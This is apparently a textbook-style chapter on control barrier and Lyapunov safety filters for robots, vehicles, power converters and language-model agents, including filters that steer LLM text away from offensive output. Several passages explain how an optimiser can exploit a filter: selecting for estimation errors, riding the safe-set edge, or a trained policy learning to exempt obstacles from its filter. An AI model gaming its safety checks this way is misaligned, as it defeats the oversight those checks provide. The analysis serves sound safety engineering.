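The leaky energy rule shows how a search can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a tester releases the mass at x1 = 1 and picks commands at random from those the rule allows. On average, these commands brake at half force, which brings the mass nearly to rest within half a swing. The energy falls so fast that the tester would probably never notice the leak. But an optimiser rewarded for large swings pushes only at the turns, so the amplitude grows without limit.

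Selection affects measurement errors in the same way. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, and the filter's estimate of h for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 m. If the planner chose without regard to these errors, the chosen plan's error would average zero. If it chose the plan whose h was most overestimated, the average would be about 3.2 m. A planner can select for overestimates without any information about the errors, as long as plans score better when they look safer than they are.

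A margin that covers the worst case protects against both kinds of error. If M is correct, the condition x2u ≤ −MT|u|/2 ensures that no push can increase the potential, however long the optimiser searches for one. A margin based on recorded behaviour is less secure. Alan and colleagues measured their 4 m/s² discrepancy under one hand-designed controller. An optimiser that switched abruptly from full acceleration to full braking could cause a larger one, because a delayed actuator would still be carrying out the old command.

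The same distinction applies to outside disturbances, which may be random, like gusts that push in all directions, or chosen by an adversary to do the most harm. Garg and colleagues consider groups of robots in which some may be hostile. They have each normal robot assume that the hostile ones will choose the most harmful inputs available to them, which works against any strategy but leaves the normal robots less room to move.

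*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) proposes a defence intended to be less restrictive. It trains an adversary to make the machine fail with as little total disturbance as possible while a fixed fallback controller is driving. The potential at each state is the least total disturbance needed to cause a failure from there. If the potential is at least D, no disturbance totalling less than D can cause a failure under the fallback. The filter lets the nominal controller act while the potential is above D and the quadratic program has a solution. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback.

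A limit on total effort allows brief, strong pushes that would break a limit on force at each instant, but the total accumulates over the whole run. If effort is force multiplied by time, a steady push of 0.1 reaches a limit of 1 after 10 units of time, and the guarantee no longer applies after that.

In simulation, a robot had to cross a crowd of faster-moving agents that an adversary could briefly push towards it. Filters designed for a small maximum push protected the robot too little, while those designed for a large one often kept it from getting across. The new filter balanced safety and progress better than any of them. It also performed best when six simulated robots had to swap places with a delay that was not present in training.

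In hardware tests, a four-legged robot had to avoid a drone that turned towards it at unpredictable moments, and the new filter had the highest safety rate. In their paper, So and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not automatically extend to the learned potential. The attackers in these tests also appear to have followed a fixed rule of moving towards the robot, which is a weaker test than searching for flaws in the finished filter.

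An attacker trained alongside a controller, as in the Go2 tests by Oh and colleagues, has a similar limitation. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) warns that a policy that stays within its damage budget against its training opponents may exceed it against a new one. The paper therefore measures how exploitable a policy is by testing it against several opponents and using the result against the strongest, not the average.

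## What can an optimiser still do while obeying the constraint?

If the barrier is valid, the model is exact and the filter never fails, the machine stays in its safe set. It may still never finish its job, and it may do harm that neither h nor V measures.

### A robot that stops in front of an obstacle

Take a robot on a flat floor whose command is its velocity, so dx/dt = u. Its goal is the origin, and its nominal controller, u = −x, drives straight towards it. A pillar with a radius of 1 m stands at (3, 0), and the barrier is

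h = (x1 − 3)² + x2² − 1

L_fh is zero and L_gh is 2(x1 − 3, x2). When the robot reaches (4, 0), the pillar is directly between it and the goal. The nominal command is (−4, 0), and the projection formula adds a correction of (4, 0). The robot therefore stops 4 m from its goal and stays there, although it could drive round the pillar.

Control engineers call such a point an undesired equilibrium, or a deadlock. The same thing happens when two robots meet head-on while trying to swap places, because each is a round obstacle in the other's path.

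In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that if a nominal controller would reach the goal from any starting point, adding a filter can create equilibria only on the edge of the safe set. Whenever the filter alters a command, dh/dt equals −α(h). At an equilibrium dh/dt is zero, so h must be zero. Since α(0) is zero for every α, an engineer cannot remove these equilibria by choosing a different α.

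Whether a robot gets stuck in practice depends on how it moves near the stall point. Let φ be the robot's angle round the pillar, measured from the front. At the pillar's edge, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the pillar, and the rest slides the robot away from the front at 3 sin φ metres per second. A robot that arrives 1 mm off centre is a third of the way round to the back within about 2.5 seconds. The stall point is therefore a saddle point, which attracts robots only along the line directly in front of the pillar.

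Now suppose the controller corrects sideways errors six times as strongly, with u = −(x1, 6x2). Without the pillar, the robot would still reach the goal from anywhere. With it, the sliding speed becomes

sin φ (3 − 5 cos φ)

which is negative for angles below 53 degrees. A robot that touches the pillar within 53 degrees of the front slides back to the front and stops. One that starts at (8, 2) gets stuck in this way.

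This controller moves down the gradient of V = ½x1² + 3x2², which rises from 8 at the front of the pillar to 8.4 at 53 degrees round it. The robot is trapped because the filtered command never raises V at the edge. With any sideways gain below 4, V falls all the way round from the front, so the stall becomes a saddle again.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found that a quadratic program combining a hard barrier constraint with a relaxed control Lyapunov function (CLF) constraint can trap a robot at a stable equilibrium away from its goal. In their simulation, the robot gets stuck at an obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3), on the side opposite the goal. It fails to reach the goal even when it starts well away from the obstacle, at (4, 4).

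The paper's stability test compares the curvature of V's level set with that of the obstacle. If V's level set curves more sharply, the stall attracts robots from both sides. As printed, the condition must hold in every direction, but the paper's own example fails it, with a value of 3 along the obstacle's edge and −2 across it. Only the value along the edge matters, because the barrier condition governs motion across it.

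The relaxed program can also stop a machine far from any obstacle. Suppose dx/dt = x + u, so the machine drifts away from its target at x = 0 without input, and the program minimises u² + pδ², where δ is the permitted shortfall in V's rate of decrease. If V = ½x² and the required rate of decrease is V, the machine settles where V = 1/p. For p = 100, it stops 0.14 from the target, because reducing the shortfall further would take more input and increase u² + pδ².

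### Corners, orbits and runaway motion

Two obstacles can trap a robot that would get past either one alone. If two overlapping pillars of the same size, centred at (3, 0.8) and (3, −0.8), replace the single pillar, their edges meet in a notch at (3.6, 0). Under the original controller, u = −x, the nominal command there is (−3.6, 0). The two barriers together cancel this command, and a robot pushed slightly out of the notch goes back in.

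*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) extends the earlier theory to systems with several safety boundaries. The system can stall where boundaries meet if some combination of pushes away from them cancels the nominal motion. The stall is always stable if there are as many boundaries as state variables and the boundaries' gradients are independent, so two such boundaries are enough in the plane.

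A filtered machine can also keep moving indefinitely without reaching its goal. Mestres and colleagues describe a simulated machine in three dimensions with a spherical obstacle of radius 1, centred 2 units from the goal. The nominal motion spirals in towards the line through the goal and the obstacle's centre while moving more slowly along that line. At one circle on the sphere, the filter cancels all of this motion except the rotation, so the machine orbits there indefinitely. This repeating path, called a limit cycle, exists for every choice of α.

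The orbit in this example is unstable because, by the same calculation as for the pillar, a small push one way makes the machine stall at the front of the sphere, and a small push the other way lets it pass. For machines with two state variables and a finite number of obstacles, Mestres and colleagues prove that a linear α with a steep enough slope rules out limit cycles.

The state can even grow without limit inside the safe set. Consider a simplified reactor, where x1 is the temperature above its target and x2 is the heating rate, with negative values for cooling:

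dx1/dt = x1 + x2
dx2/dt = u

To stop a pipe from freezing, engineers require x2 ≥ −1. The barrier h = x2 + 1 is valid because u can always raise x2. But if the temperature x1 is above 1, even the strongest permitted cooling can't stop it from rising. Starting at 1.5 with full cooling, x1 passes 11 after three units of time, while h never becomes negative.

This reactor is an example of a general result by Mestres and colleagues. For any linear machine with fewer inputs than state variables, there is a safe set in which some starting states lead to unbounded motion under every controller that obeys the limit. If the edge of the safe set is bounded, as it is around a pillar, a linear α with a steep enough slope keeps the motion bounded.

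### Can a better controller remove the stall?

With a single obstacle in the plane, at least one stall remains. Robots pass the pillar on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. If the command varies continuously with position, a robot that starts on the boundary between these two regions can do neither. Mestres and colleagues prove that if every stall is either a saddle or stable, saddles outnumber stable stalls by one, so the total is odd. The pillar has one saddle under u = −x, and two saddles and a stable stall under the controller with the stronger sideways correction. The best possible outcome is therefore a single saddle, because small disturbances will normally push the robot away from it.

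If the safe set is a bounded region, such as a room without obstacles, the number of stalls is even and can be zero. Using a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function for the nominal closed loop as the safe set gives zero stalls. The filter then never has to intervene, but the engineer needs a verified nominal controller, which an open-ended optimiser does not provide.

In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) search for a nominal controller that works well with its filter. Their method adjusts the controller's gains, the slope of α and the weights that define the "closest" command. It simulates the filtered robot from 512 starting points at a time and reduces an objective based on the robot's distance from the goal. A Lyapunov condition keeps the nominal controller stabilising throughout training.

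Three simulations tested the method on a planar robot like the one above. In a disc-shaped safe set, the initial controller produced one stable stall and one unstable stall, and training removed both. With one round obstacle, training removed the stable stall and left what appeared to be a single unstable one. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, the initial controller had three stable stalls, and only unstable ones remained after training. In every test, all the sampled robots reached the goal after training.

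These results apply to linear controllers on a very simple robot, and a finite sample of starting points could miss a small trap. The method also depends on an objective that rewards arrival. If the objective gave a higher score for standing still, the optimiser would have no incentive to remove a stall. The barrier alone would let it keep the pillar robot still, because the command u = 0 is admissible everywhere in the safe set.

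Some safe sets make the goal unreachable from certain starting points, whatever the controller. In one example from Mestres and colleagues' paper, dx1/dt = −x2 and the goal is at x1 = 0. The safe set requires x2 to be at least zero when x1 is between −2 and −1, so x1 can never increase there. No controller, however well trained, can take a machine across this strip from the left, so the engineer would have to change the safe set.

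### Requiring progress towards the goal

Requiring V to decrease stops an optimiser from waiting when it could make progress, but it can't always prevent a stall next to an obstacle. At (4, 0), in front of the pillar, V = ½(x1² + x2²) falls only if the robot moves left, which the barrier constraint rules out. As with the cruise-control car at 40 m, no command satisfies both requirements. If the decrease requirement is relaxed, the robot may stop.

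Wang, Margellos and Papachristodoulou (2024), in *Safe and Stable Filter Design*, reduce this conflict by designing V and h together. Their filter brings the machine to the goal from any state in a region around it and creates no stalls in the interior of the safe set. The filter does not need a stabilising nominal controller, so it suits an unverified optimiser. But they note that it may be impossible to reconcile V and h at every state when the unsafe region is bounded, as with the pillar.

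Reis and colleagues (2020) instead let the controller rotate V about the goal. An extra constraint stops the gradients of V and h from lining up near the obstacle, which removes the stalls on its edge. In simulation, the robots that had been stuck then reached the goal. The proof covers a single convex obstacle and rules out only equilibria on the edge, so it does not by itself guarantee that the robot reaches the goal from every starting point. Rotating V can also decrease it while the robot stays still, so a decrease in V no longer shows that the robot has moved.

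Another approach, a reach-avoid requirement, is to protect the set of states from which the goal is still reachable. Oh and colleagues applied it to the gap-jumping robot dog and to simulated races between one-tenth-scale cars. The target was to be at least a car's length ahead of the opponent, and an overtake counted once the car had held its lead for five seconds. The same planner proposed the commands in every case. The table gives averages over 1,000 races for each filter.

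| What the filter protects | Races without a collision | Overtakes per race | Time for two laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 98.2% | 1.0 | 111 s |
| Safety until the car is ahead | 56.8% | 3.6 | 116 s |
| Safety before and after getting ahead | 98.0% | 9.6 | 97 s |

With the safety-only filter, the car often stayed stuck behind a slower opponent. With the third filter, it overtook almost ten times as often, with nearly the same collision rate. But like the gap-jumping filter, the third filter would let an optimiser wait forever. A deadline would prevent this if the filter also required the car to remain able to meet it, because the set of acceptable states would shrink as time ran out.

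The second filter's results show how much the wording of the requirement matters. Its target was to get ahead safely, with no condition on what happened afterwards, and 43 per cent of its races included a collision. Errors in the learned values may have contributed, but the third filter also used learned values and had far fewer collisions.

### Working at the edge of the safe set

If an optimiser would get more reward by going further than the barrier permits, its best admissible behaviour is usually at or near that limit. Suppose the cruise-control car is rewarded for following closely. With α(h) = γh and γ = 1 per second, an optimiser that always commands more acceleration than the filter allows makes h shrink as e^(−t). If h starts at 20 m, it is 13 cm after five seconds. With a smaller γ, h shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero.

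The barrier counts every state with h ≥ 0 as safe, but a small fault does more damage near the edge of the safe set. The barrier built from emergency braking, for example, requires a gap of at least 5 m and assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s². At 18 m/s behind a car doing 10 m/s, the edge is at a gap of 10.3 m, where full braking is the only admissible command. With a steep α, an optimiser rewarded for speed will brake at almost the last moment. If worn brakes deliver only 5.4 m/s², the gap shrinks to 4.4 m. A controller that starts braking 2 m further back keeps a gap of 6.4 m with the same worn brakes.

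A filter can pass years of tests under a cautious nominal controller and still fail soon after an optimiser replaces that controller. The proof is equally valid in both cases, but the cautious controller kept a margin that the proof did not require.

Engineers can build the margin into the constraint by requiring

dh/dt ≥ −γ(h − m)

for some m > 0. The optimiser then moves to the new edge, where h = m. In the braking example, a margin of 0.6 m is enough to absorb the loss of braking at this speed. Engineers must first confirm that the smaller set is still one the machine can stay in.

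### Harm that the constraint does not measure

Suppose a robot arm carries an open pan of hot oil across a kitchen. To protect the cook, a filter keeps the gripper at least 0.5 m away from them, where h is the distance minus 0.5 m. Because h doesn't include the oil or its temperature, the filter treats a full pan the same as an empty one. It hardly restricts the wrist joint that tips the pan, as with the motor that turned a camera.

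An optimiser can spill the oil even if it gets no reward for doing so. When the pan has a steady acceleration a, the oil's surface tilts to a slope of a/g, where g is 9.8 m/s². In a pan 30 cm wide with 4 cm between the oil and the rim, the oil overflows when a exceeds 9.8 × 0.04/0.15, or about 2.6 m/s².

The distance limit can even cause the spill. Suppose the direct path is 2 m long and the arm accelerates at 2.4 m/s² for half of it and brakes equally hard for the other half. The trip takes 1.8 seconds and no oil spills. If the filter forces a 2.5 m detour round the cook, the arm has to accelerate 25 per cent harder, at 3 m/s², to arrive in the same time, and the oil overflows. The optimiser can recover the lost time this way because the constraint doesn't limit acceleration.

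None of the remedies for stalls would prevent the spill. A decrease requirement on the distance to the delivery point would make the arm move faster, and a retrained nominal controller would find faster routes. A reach-avoid filter would preserve the arm's ability to deliver the pan, whether or not the oil stayed in it. They all help the arm complete the task as the engineer specified it, and that specification doesn't mention spilling the oil.

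The engineer can fix this by adding the arm's acceleration and the oil's level and temperature to the state. The engineer can then require a lower acceleration when the pan is full and a greater distance when the oil is hot. The enlarged system needs new sensors, a model of how the oil moves and a new proof that the requirements are compatible. Each extra variable makes that proof harder.

Sometimes the state already contains the missing variable and only the barrier has to change. The reactor's temperature is part of its state, so engineers can add the limit x1 ≤ 0.9. The high-order barrier method, with both rates equal to 1, then adds the condition x2 ≤ 0.9 − 2x1, which makes the reactor start cooling early. The cooling limit, x2 ≥ −1, still applies. If its barrier uses α(h) = h and the cooling rate can change as fast as necessary, some input always satisfies both requirements, and the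 reactor cannot enter the runaway states.

Engineers first have to notice the omission, and the filter's records will not show it because h stays positive throughout the spill, just as it does while the reactor overheats. To find such failures, they have to measure the harm separately, for instance by checking the kitchen floor for oil.

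## On which robots, vehicles and AI systems is the constraint enforced?

Most published tests of barrier and Lyapunov constraints use simulations or laboratory robots. The best-known safety filter in everyday use runs on fighter aircraft, but it uses a different rule. More recently, researchers have applied the mathematics of barrier and Lyapunov constraints to language models and to robot policies that follow written instructions.

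### Robots that walk, balance and drive

A robot walking over stepping stones falls if a foot misses a stone by even a few centimetres. The limit applies only at the end of the step, when the foot lands, whereas a barrier has to hold at every instant. Ames and colleagues describe a solution that uses two circles in the vertical plane in which the foot swings. The inner circle crosses the ground at the near edge of the next stone, and the outer circle crosses it at the far edge. A foot that swings forward between the two circles can only come down on the stone. If d1 and d2 are the foot's distances from the centres of the outer and inner circles, and R1 and R2 are the radii, the barriers are

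h1 = R1 − d1 and h2 = d2 − R2

Both depend only on position, so the controller enforces them as exponential CBFs.

The same controller uses a CLF to keep the robot close to a walking pattern computed in advance. V can jump upwards when a foot hits the ground, because the impact changes the joint velocities almost instantly. The controller therefore has to make V fall fast enough during each step to outweigh the jump at the end. In simulations of DURUS, a two-legged robot, both barriers stayed non-negative as the spacing of the stones varied.

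In one hardware experiment, researchers rebuilt a commercial Segway with new electronics and required its body to stay within 15 degrees of upright. They computed the safe set by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, on a grid of about 422,000 states, and fitted a polynomial to it, because barriers on the angle alone would have ignored the limits on motor voltage, speed and rotation rate. A small onboard computer solved the filter's quadratic program in 0.4 milliseconds on average.

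The nominal controller then commanded the Segway to sway by more than 15 degrees, and the Segway stayed within that limit only with the filter on. When somebody kicked it, it stayed up with the filter and fell over without it. These demonstrations are convincing, but the polynomial only approximates the computed set, so the reachability result does not prove that the polynomial is a valid barrier.

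The lane-keeping barrier with limits of 0.9 m and 0.3 g was designed for a car, but the hardware test by Ames and colleagues used Khepera robots, which are small wheeled laboratory machines. One robot had to stay in its lane and keep a minimum time gap behind another, while a CLF drew it towards its set speed. Both barriers stayed positive in simulation and in the experiment. The full-scale lorry-cab tests by Alan and colleagues are better evidence for how the method works on road vehicles.

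### Teams of robots

A barrier can also stop a robot from running out of power. Let E be the energy in its battery, E_min the reserve it must keep, and ρ(p) the energy it needs to reach a charging station from its position p. The barrier is

h = E − E_min − ρ(p)

If the battery is at 50 per cent, the reserve is 10 per cent and the trip to a charger would take 25 per cent, h is 15. The robot may keep working, but it must turn back before h reaches zero.

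Ames and colleagues describe a test in which six real ground robots with simulated batteries monitored a rectangular area for much longer than one charge would last. Barriers prevented overcharging and kept the robots a minimum distance apart, while two more robots drove around as obstacles. The monitoring task was a constraint with slack, so a robot could neglect it to recharge or avoid a collision. The robots avoided the obstacles, took turns charging and kept the area covered.

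The test took place in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech where outside users can run their own code on the robots over the internet. The Robotarium also uses barrier constraints in its regular operation to stop that code from causing collisions. This use is modest, but it is relevant because the laboratory cannot verify every program that users submit.

The hardware evidence for drones comes from the quadrotor flights by Garg and colleagues. The evidence for robots that touch things comes from the teleoperation experiment with a legged robot's arm. Both are laboratory tests described earlier.

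### A power converter

An inverter turns direct current, such as that from solar panels, into alternating current for the grid. Too much current can damage it. When the grid voltage suddenly drops, the inverter's outer control loops may set a current target above its safe limit, and the excess current can develop within a few milliseconds.

Pokharel, Ataei and colleagues, in *Safe Control of Grid-Following Inverters using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, simulated a 100 kVA inverter with a current limit of 224.5 A during a 20-millisecond voltage drop. The current peaked at 237.8 A under a conventional controller and 240.8 A under a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard optimal controller. With the barrier constraint, it peaked at 219.5 A. The current waveform was also cleaner, with total harmonic distortion of 3.46 per cent, compared with 4.72 and 5.63 per cent under the other two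 controllers.

The danger depends on the size of the inverter's current, √(i_d² + i_q²), but Pokharel and colleagues limit the components i_d and i_q separately, with h_d = i_d,max − i_d and a matching h_q. If both limits were 224.5 A, the barriers would allow a current of about 317 A. They would also allow a negative component of any size. A single barrier on i_d² + i_q² would prevent both problems.

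The control Lyapunov function (CLF), V, appears only in the quadratic program's objective. This steers the controller towards commands that lower V, but no constraint requires V to decrease. The paper still describes the CLF as a guarantee of stability.

Speed matters more for the inverter than for most robots because it switches 10,000 times a second, leaving 100 microseconds to compute each solution. The MATLAB prototype took 271.5 microseconds, too long for real use, but a preliminary C++ version took about 4 microseconds.

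### Aircraft and spacecraft

The US Air Force has flown the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters since 2014, and credits it with saving several pilots. While the pilot flies, the system predicts the path the aircraft would take if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself and then returns control to the pilot.

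Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's trajectory and switches control, as in Simplex, rather than enforcing a Lyapunov or barrier inequality. One could define h as the smallest clearance along the predicted path, as in the barriers built from emergency manoeuvres. A barrier filter would then limit how fast h may fall, and with a small γ it would start to resist the pilot well above the ground. Auto GCAS does not intervene until h reaches a fixed margin. The pilot's exposure, in the sense used for optimisers, is 100 per cent until then and zero during the recovery.

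The choice suits a fighter, whose pilot often has good reason to dive towards the ground. The system's designers ranked avoiding interference with the pilot above preventing collisions. They could delay the recovery manoeuvre because it is short and engineers know how the aircraft behaves during it.

ASTM F3269, a standard first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, sets out a run-time assurance architecture for aircraft that follows the same pattern as Simplex. Engineers have to supply strong evidence for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function instead of for the complex function being monitored.

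The standard does not prescribe a mathematical form for the monitor's test. An engineer could use a barrier function, a Lyapunov level or a simulated escape path, but would have to justify the choice to the aviation authority. A proof that h is valid for a model would be only part of the justification, which also has to cover the sensors, the software and the computer.

For spacecraft, researchers have used barriers on docking in simulation. The ablation study by Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues included docking tasks in which a learned policy had to approach another craft, with a speed limit that fell as the distance shrank. If r is the distance, v the relative speed, and v0 and k are constants, the constraint function is

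h = v0 + kr − v

This resembles the headway rule for cars. The optimiser can choose any approach path, but it has to arrive slowly.

### Robot policies that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learns mainly from demonstrations, and nobody can check in advance every movement it might produce. Researchers often test safety filters for such models on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles near the objects the robot has to move. The tests usually use π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

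*VLSA* (2025) adds a filter called AEGIS after the policy. A vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle from the instruction and the scene. The filter models the obstacle's shape and position, and a quadratic program corrects any movement that would break the barrier condition.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports results for AEGIS and for its own method, which applies constraints while the model is generating the movement. The averages across the eight test settings that involve picking up different objects are as follows.

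| Method | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23% | 54% | 223 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 75% | 80% | 201 |
| π0.5 with constrained generation | 84% | 86% | 306 |

Both methods raised the completion rate as well as the safety rate. A robot that knocks things over often spoils its own task, so avoiding collisions can also help it finish. Results varied widely between settings. AEGIS avoided collisions in every run in two of the eight settings but in only 32 per cent of runs in another, and constrained generation avoided them in 46 per cent of runs in its worst setting.

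A large vision-language model is too slow to run at every control step, so filters that rely on one typically identify obstacles once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test filters on obstacles that move after that. Their own filter, KNOWS, tracks every object and updates its position 20 times a second. They compare it with no filter and with a filter that receives an obstacle's exact position at the start but never updates it. The table averages their results over four groups of tasks.

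| Obstacles | Filter | Tasks completed | Runs with a collision | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | None | 56% | 82% | 16% |
| Still | Set once at the start | 70% | 21% | 59% |
| Still | KNOWS | 69% | 27% | 57% |
| Moving | None | 69% | 76% | 21% |
| Moving | Set once at the start | 64% | 71% | 26% |
| Moving | KNOWS | 69% | 27% | 56% |

With moving obstacles, the filter set at the start was hardly better than no filter, while KNOWS did about as well as it had with stationary ones. KNOWS still had collisions in more than a quarter of its runs. One likely reason is that its barrier covers only the robot's gripper, so the rest of the arm can hit things.

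KNOWS must also exclude the object the robot is picking up from its obstacles, because the robot has to touch it. Park and colleagues found that a few of the policy's attention heads (the parts of the network that weigh different regions of the image) reliably pick out the object the policy is about to approach. The filter reads one of these heads at every step and removes the object it picks out from the list of obstacles. If no object clearly stands out, the filter treats everything as an obstacle.

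This saves a lot of computing, but it makes the constraint depend on the policy. The energy rule for the mass and spring gave the same admissible set whatever the optimiser's objective was. Here, if the policy mistakenly reaches for a wine glass, the filter may exempt the glass. The policy was frozen in these tests, so it could not adapt. If engineers trained it further with the filter running, the policy could earn more reward by attending to any object in its way, because the filter would then stop protecting that object.

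### Protecting the whole arm

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extend the barrier to every part of the robot and anything it holds. They use depth cameras to mark the occupied parts of the workspace, then obtain h by solving Poisson's equation in the free space, with h set to zero on the surface of every obstacle.

In one dimension the calculation is short. Suppose a point can move between two walls 1 m apart, at x = 0 and x = 1, and the equation is d²h/dx² = −1. The solution is

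h = x(1 − x)/2

which is zero at both walls, positive between them and largest in the middle. With α(h) = 2h, a point 10 cm from a wall may approach it at up to 22 cm per second, and a point 1 cm away at up to 2 cm per second. In three dimensions a computer solves the equation on a grid, and the result bends smoothly round obstacles of any shape.

To protect the whole arm, the filter covers its surface with sample points and applies the barrier condition to each. It also thickens every obstacle by the spacing between sample points, which protects the surface between them. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds sample points on a volume that encloses the object. The object is usually still resting on a table then, so the new points start outside the safe set, and the filter relies on the barrier's tendency to bring the system back into it.

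Solving for h on a fine grid takes too long for the whole workspace, and a coarse grid can make narrow gaps look blocked. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore use a coarse grid everywhere and a fine one around the task, and take the larger of the two values of h at each point. This is safe because the coarse grid marks a cell as occupied if any part of it is, so a positive value on either grid shows that the point is free.

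The VLA plans several movements at a time, and the filter treats this plan as a path to follow. A CLF measures the arm's distance from the path. The CLF constraint has slack, so the arm can leave the path to avoid an obstacle and return to it afterwards.

Adding the filter to π0.5 raised the share of collision-free runs on SafeLIBERO from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent, and the robot also completed more of its tasks. The researchers also tested the filter on a real Franka FR3 arm in cluttered scenes, with moving obstacles and people interfering. These tests are stronger evidence than simulation alone, although they took place in a laboratory.

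No run would have ended in a collision if the cameras had never missed part of an obstacle, the motors had closely followed the commanded joint speeds, and some set of joint speeds had always satisfied the conditions at all the sample points at once. At least one of these assumptions must have failed in most of the remaining 8.8 per cent of runs, unless the robot started them too close to an obstacle.

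### What the cameras must supply

These filters need the position and size of every obstacle, an upper bound on the error in both, and the identity of the object the robot is supposed to touch. KNOWS gets the positions from a segmentation network and depth images. It works out each object's shape only once, at the start, and if the arm hides an object, it assumes the object has not moved. All this takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, so there is almost no time left for better perception.

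*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) removes the need for explicit positions. In a simulator, where the true positions are available, a barrier function can evaluate each command exactly. The method trains a network to reproduce those evaluations from a mobile robot's colour camera images. The robot can then move among people without a depth sensor, but the barrier function's proof does not cover the network's errors.

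Images also leave out properties that matter once the robot touches something. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control, that an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with other objects uncertain. A barrier on distance doesn't need these quantities, but one that limited the force on a fragile object or kept hot oil in a pan would.

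Some filters accept limits stated in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) presents one that learns a reachability value for such limits, and describes how it fails. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other. In a block-stacking task, it reliably enforced the required order but often moved the gripper to where it could no longer pick up the next block. It also did nothing to stop the arm from hitting blocks already in the stack, because the instruction covered only the stacking order.

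### Text as a trajectory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) treats this process as the motion of a machine. The state z is the list of numbers that one of the network's inner layers computes for the latest token. Each new token moves the state to another point in the same space.

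A classifier estimates the probability c that the text so far is offensive, and the safety margin is ℓ = 0.5 − c. The value of a state is the lowest margin that the text will reach from there on:

V(z_t) = min{ ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}) }

This is the same kind of calculation as for the cart rolling towards a wall, but without braking. If V is zero or negative, the model will write something offensive without intervention. Karnik and Bansal train a small network to estimate V. When the estimate falls below a threshold, their filter tries small random changes to z and applies the one with the highest estimated V. Otherwise it changes nothing.

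The filter was tested on five open models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. On prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive text, it produced acceptable text in 54 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Two earlier control-based methods did so in 12 to 48 per cent. The filter's text also drifted further from the prompt. In one example, it turned a violent passage into a question about how the reader would feel as a snowstorm.

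The filter raises many false alarms. With Llama 2 7B, one of the five models, it caught 98 per cent of offensive responses but also flagged 25 per cent of acceptable ones. On one set of test prompts, 14 per cent of this model's responses were offensive. At that rate, about 61 per cent of alarms would be false.

The success figures need some caution too, because the same classifier defined the margin and scored the results. The filter searches for changes that raise a value learned from the classifier, so it may find text that the classifier wrongly accepts. Independent evaluation, such as by a panel of human readers, would be a better test.

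### Which assumptions lack a proof

The barrier theorems assume that the state contains everything that determines what happens next. For a language model, that state is the stored record of all the text so far, which grows with every token. Karnik and Bansal replace this record with z, a fixed-length list of numbers for the latest token, which may lose information. Two texts could have almost the same z but continue differently, so no function of z alone could give the right value for both.

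They also assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, whereas a deployed chatbot usually picks at random from several likely ones. Under their assumption, the prompt determines the whole response, so an exact V would be negative from the start whenever the response was going to be offensive. In the tests, however, the first alarm came on average between the 7th and the 12th token. The learned value is therefore useful as an early warning, but it isn't the V defined in the theory.

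There is also no proof that an admissible correction always exists for the text filter. For the car, braking always raised h enough inside a valid safe set. The text filter picks the best of the changes it has sampled, even if the estimated value remains negative. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues for more use of control theory in AI alignment, but says that any guarantee about a model's outputs has to allow for their randomness and for errors left over from training. Karnik and Bansal measure how often their filter works in experiments, but they do not provide such a guarantee.

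### Agents that act through text

The constraint can be measured more concretely when a language model acts on the world. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues define the safety margin by outcomes, such as the distance between a car and an obstacle or the money left in a budget. They train a small language model, ReGuard, as a filter. It reads only a text description of the situation, estimates the lowest margin that will follow from each action, and proposes a safer action when that estimate is negative.

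In one test, an agent had a full shopping cart and a budget of $50, and could remove up to five items before checkout. In one run, the seven items cost $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. The best result was to keep the two cheapest, for $31.46, so the exact value at the start was 50 − 31.46 = 18.54.

Without the filter, Llama 3.1 8B first removed the $68.50 and $23.95 items. The value was still 18.54, because the two cheapest items remained. The model then removed the $14.47 item. With two removals left, the lowest total it could reach was 16.99 + 34.00 = $50.99, so the value was −0.99 and the model could no longer get within the budget. It finished with a total of $118.98. Every removal lowered the cart's total, so a rule that required only this would have accepted all five.

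With ReGuard, the agent finished that run at $40.94 and stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts. The unfiltered Llama models stayed within budget for four or five. GPT-4o, a larger model with no special training for this task, also stayed within budget for seven, but eight carts are too few to rank it against the ReGuard agent.

In the main test, a language model steered a simulated car between obstacles. ReGuard's own policy reached the goal safely in 77 per cent of runs and failed in 19 per cent. A filter with direct access to the car's position reached the goal in 85 per cent. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best general-purpose model prompted to do the same job, reached it in 40 per cent.

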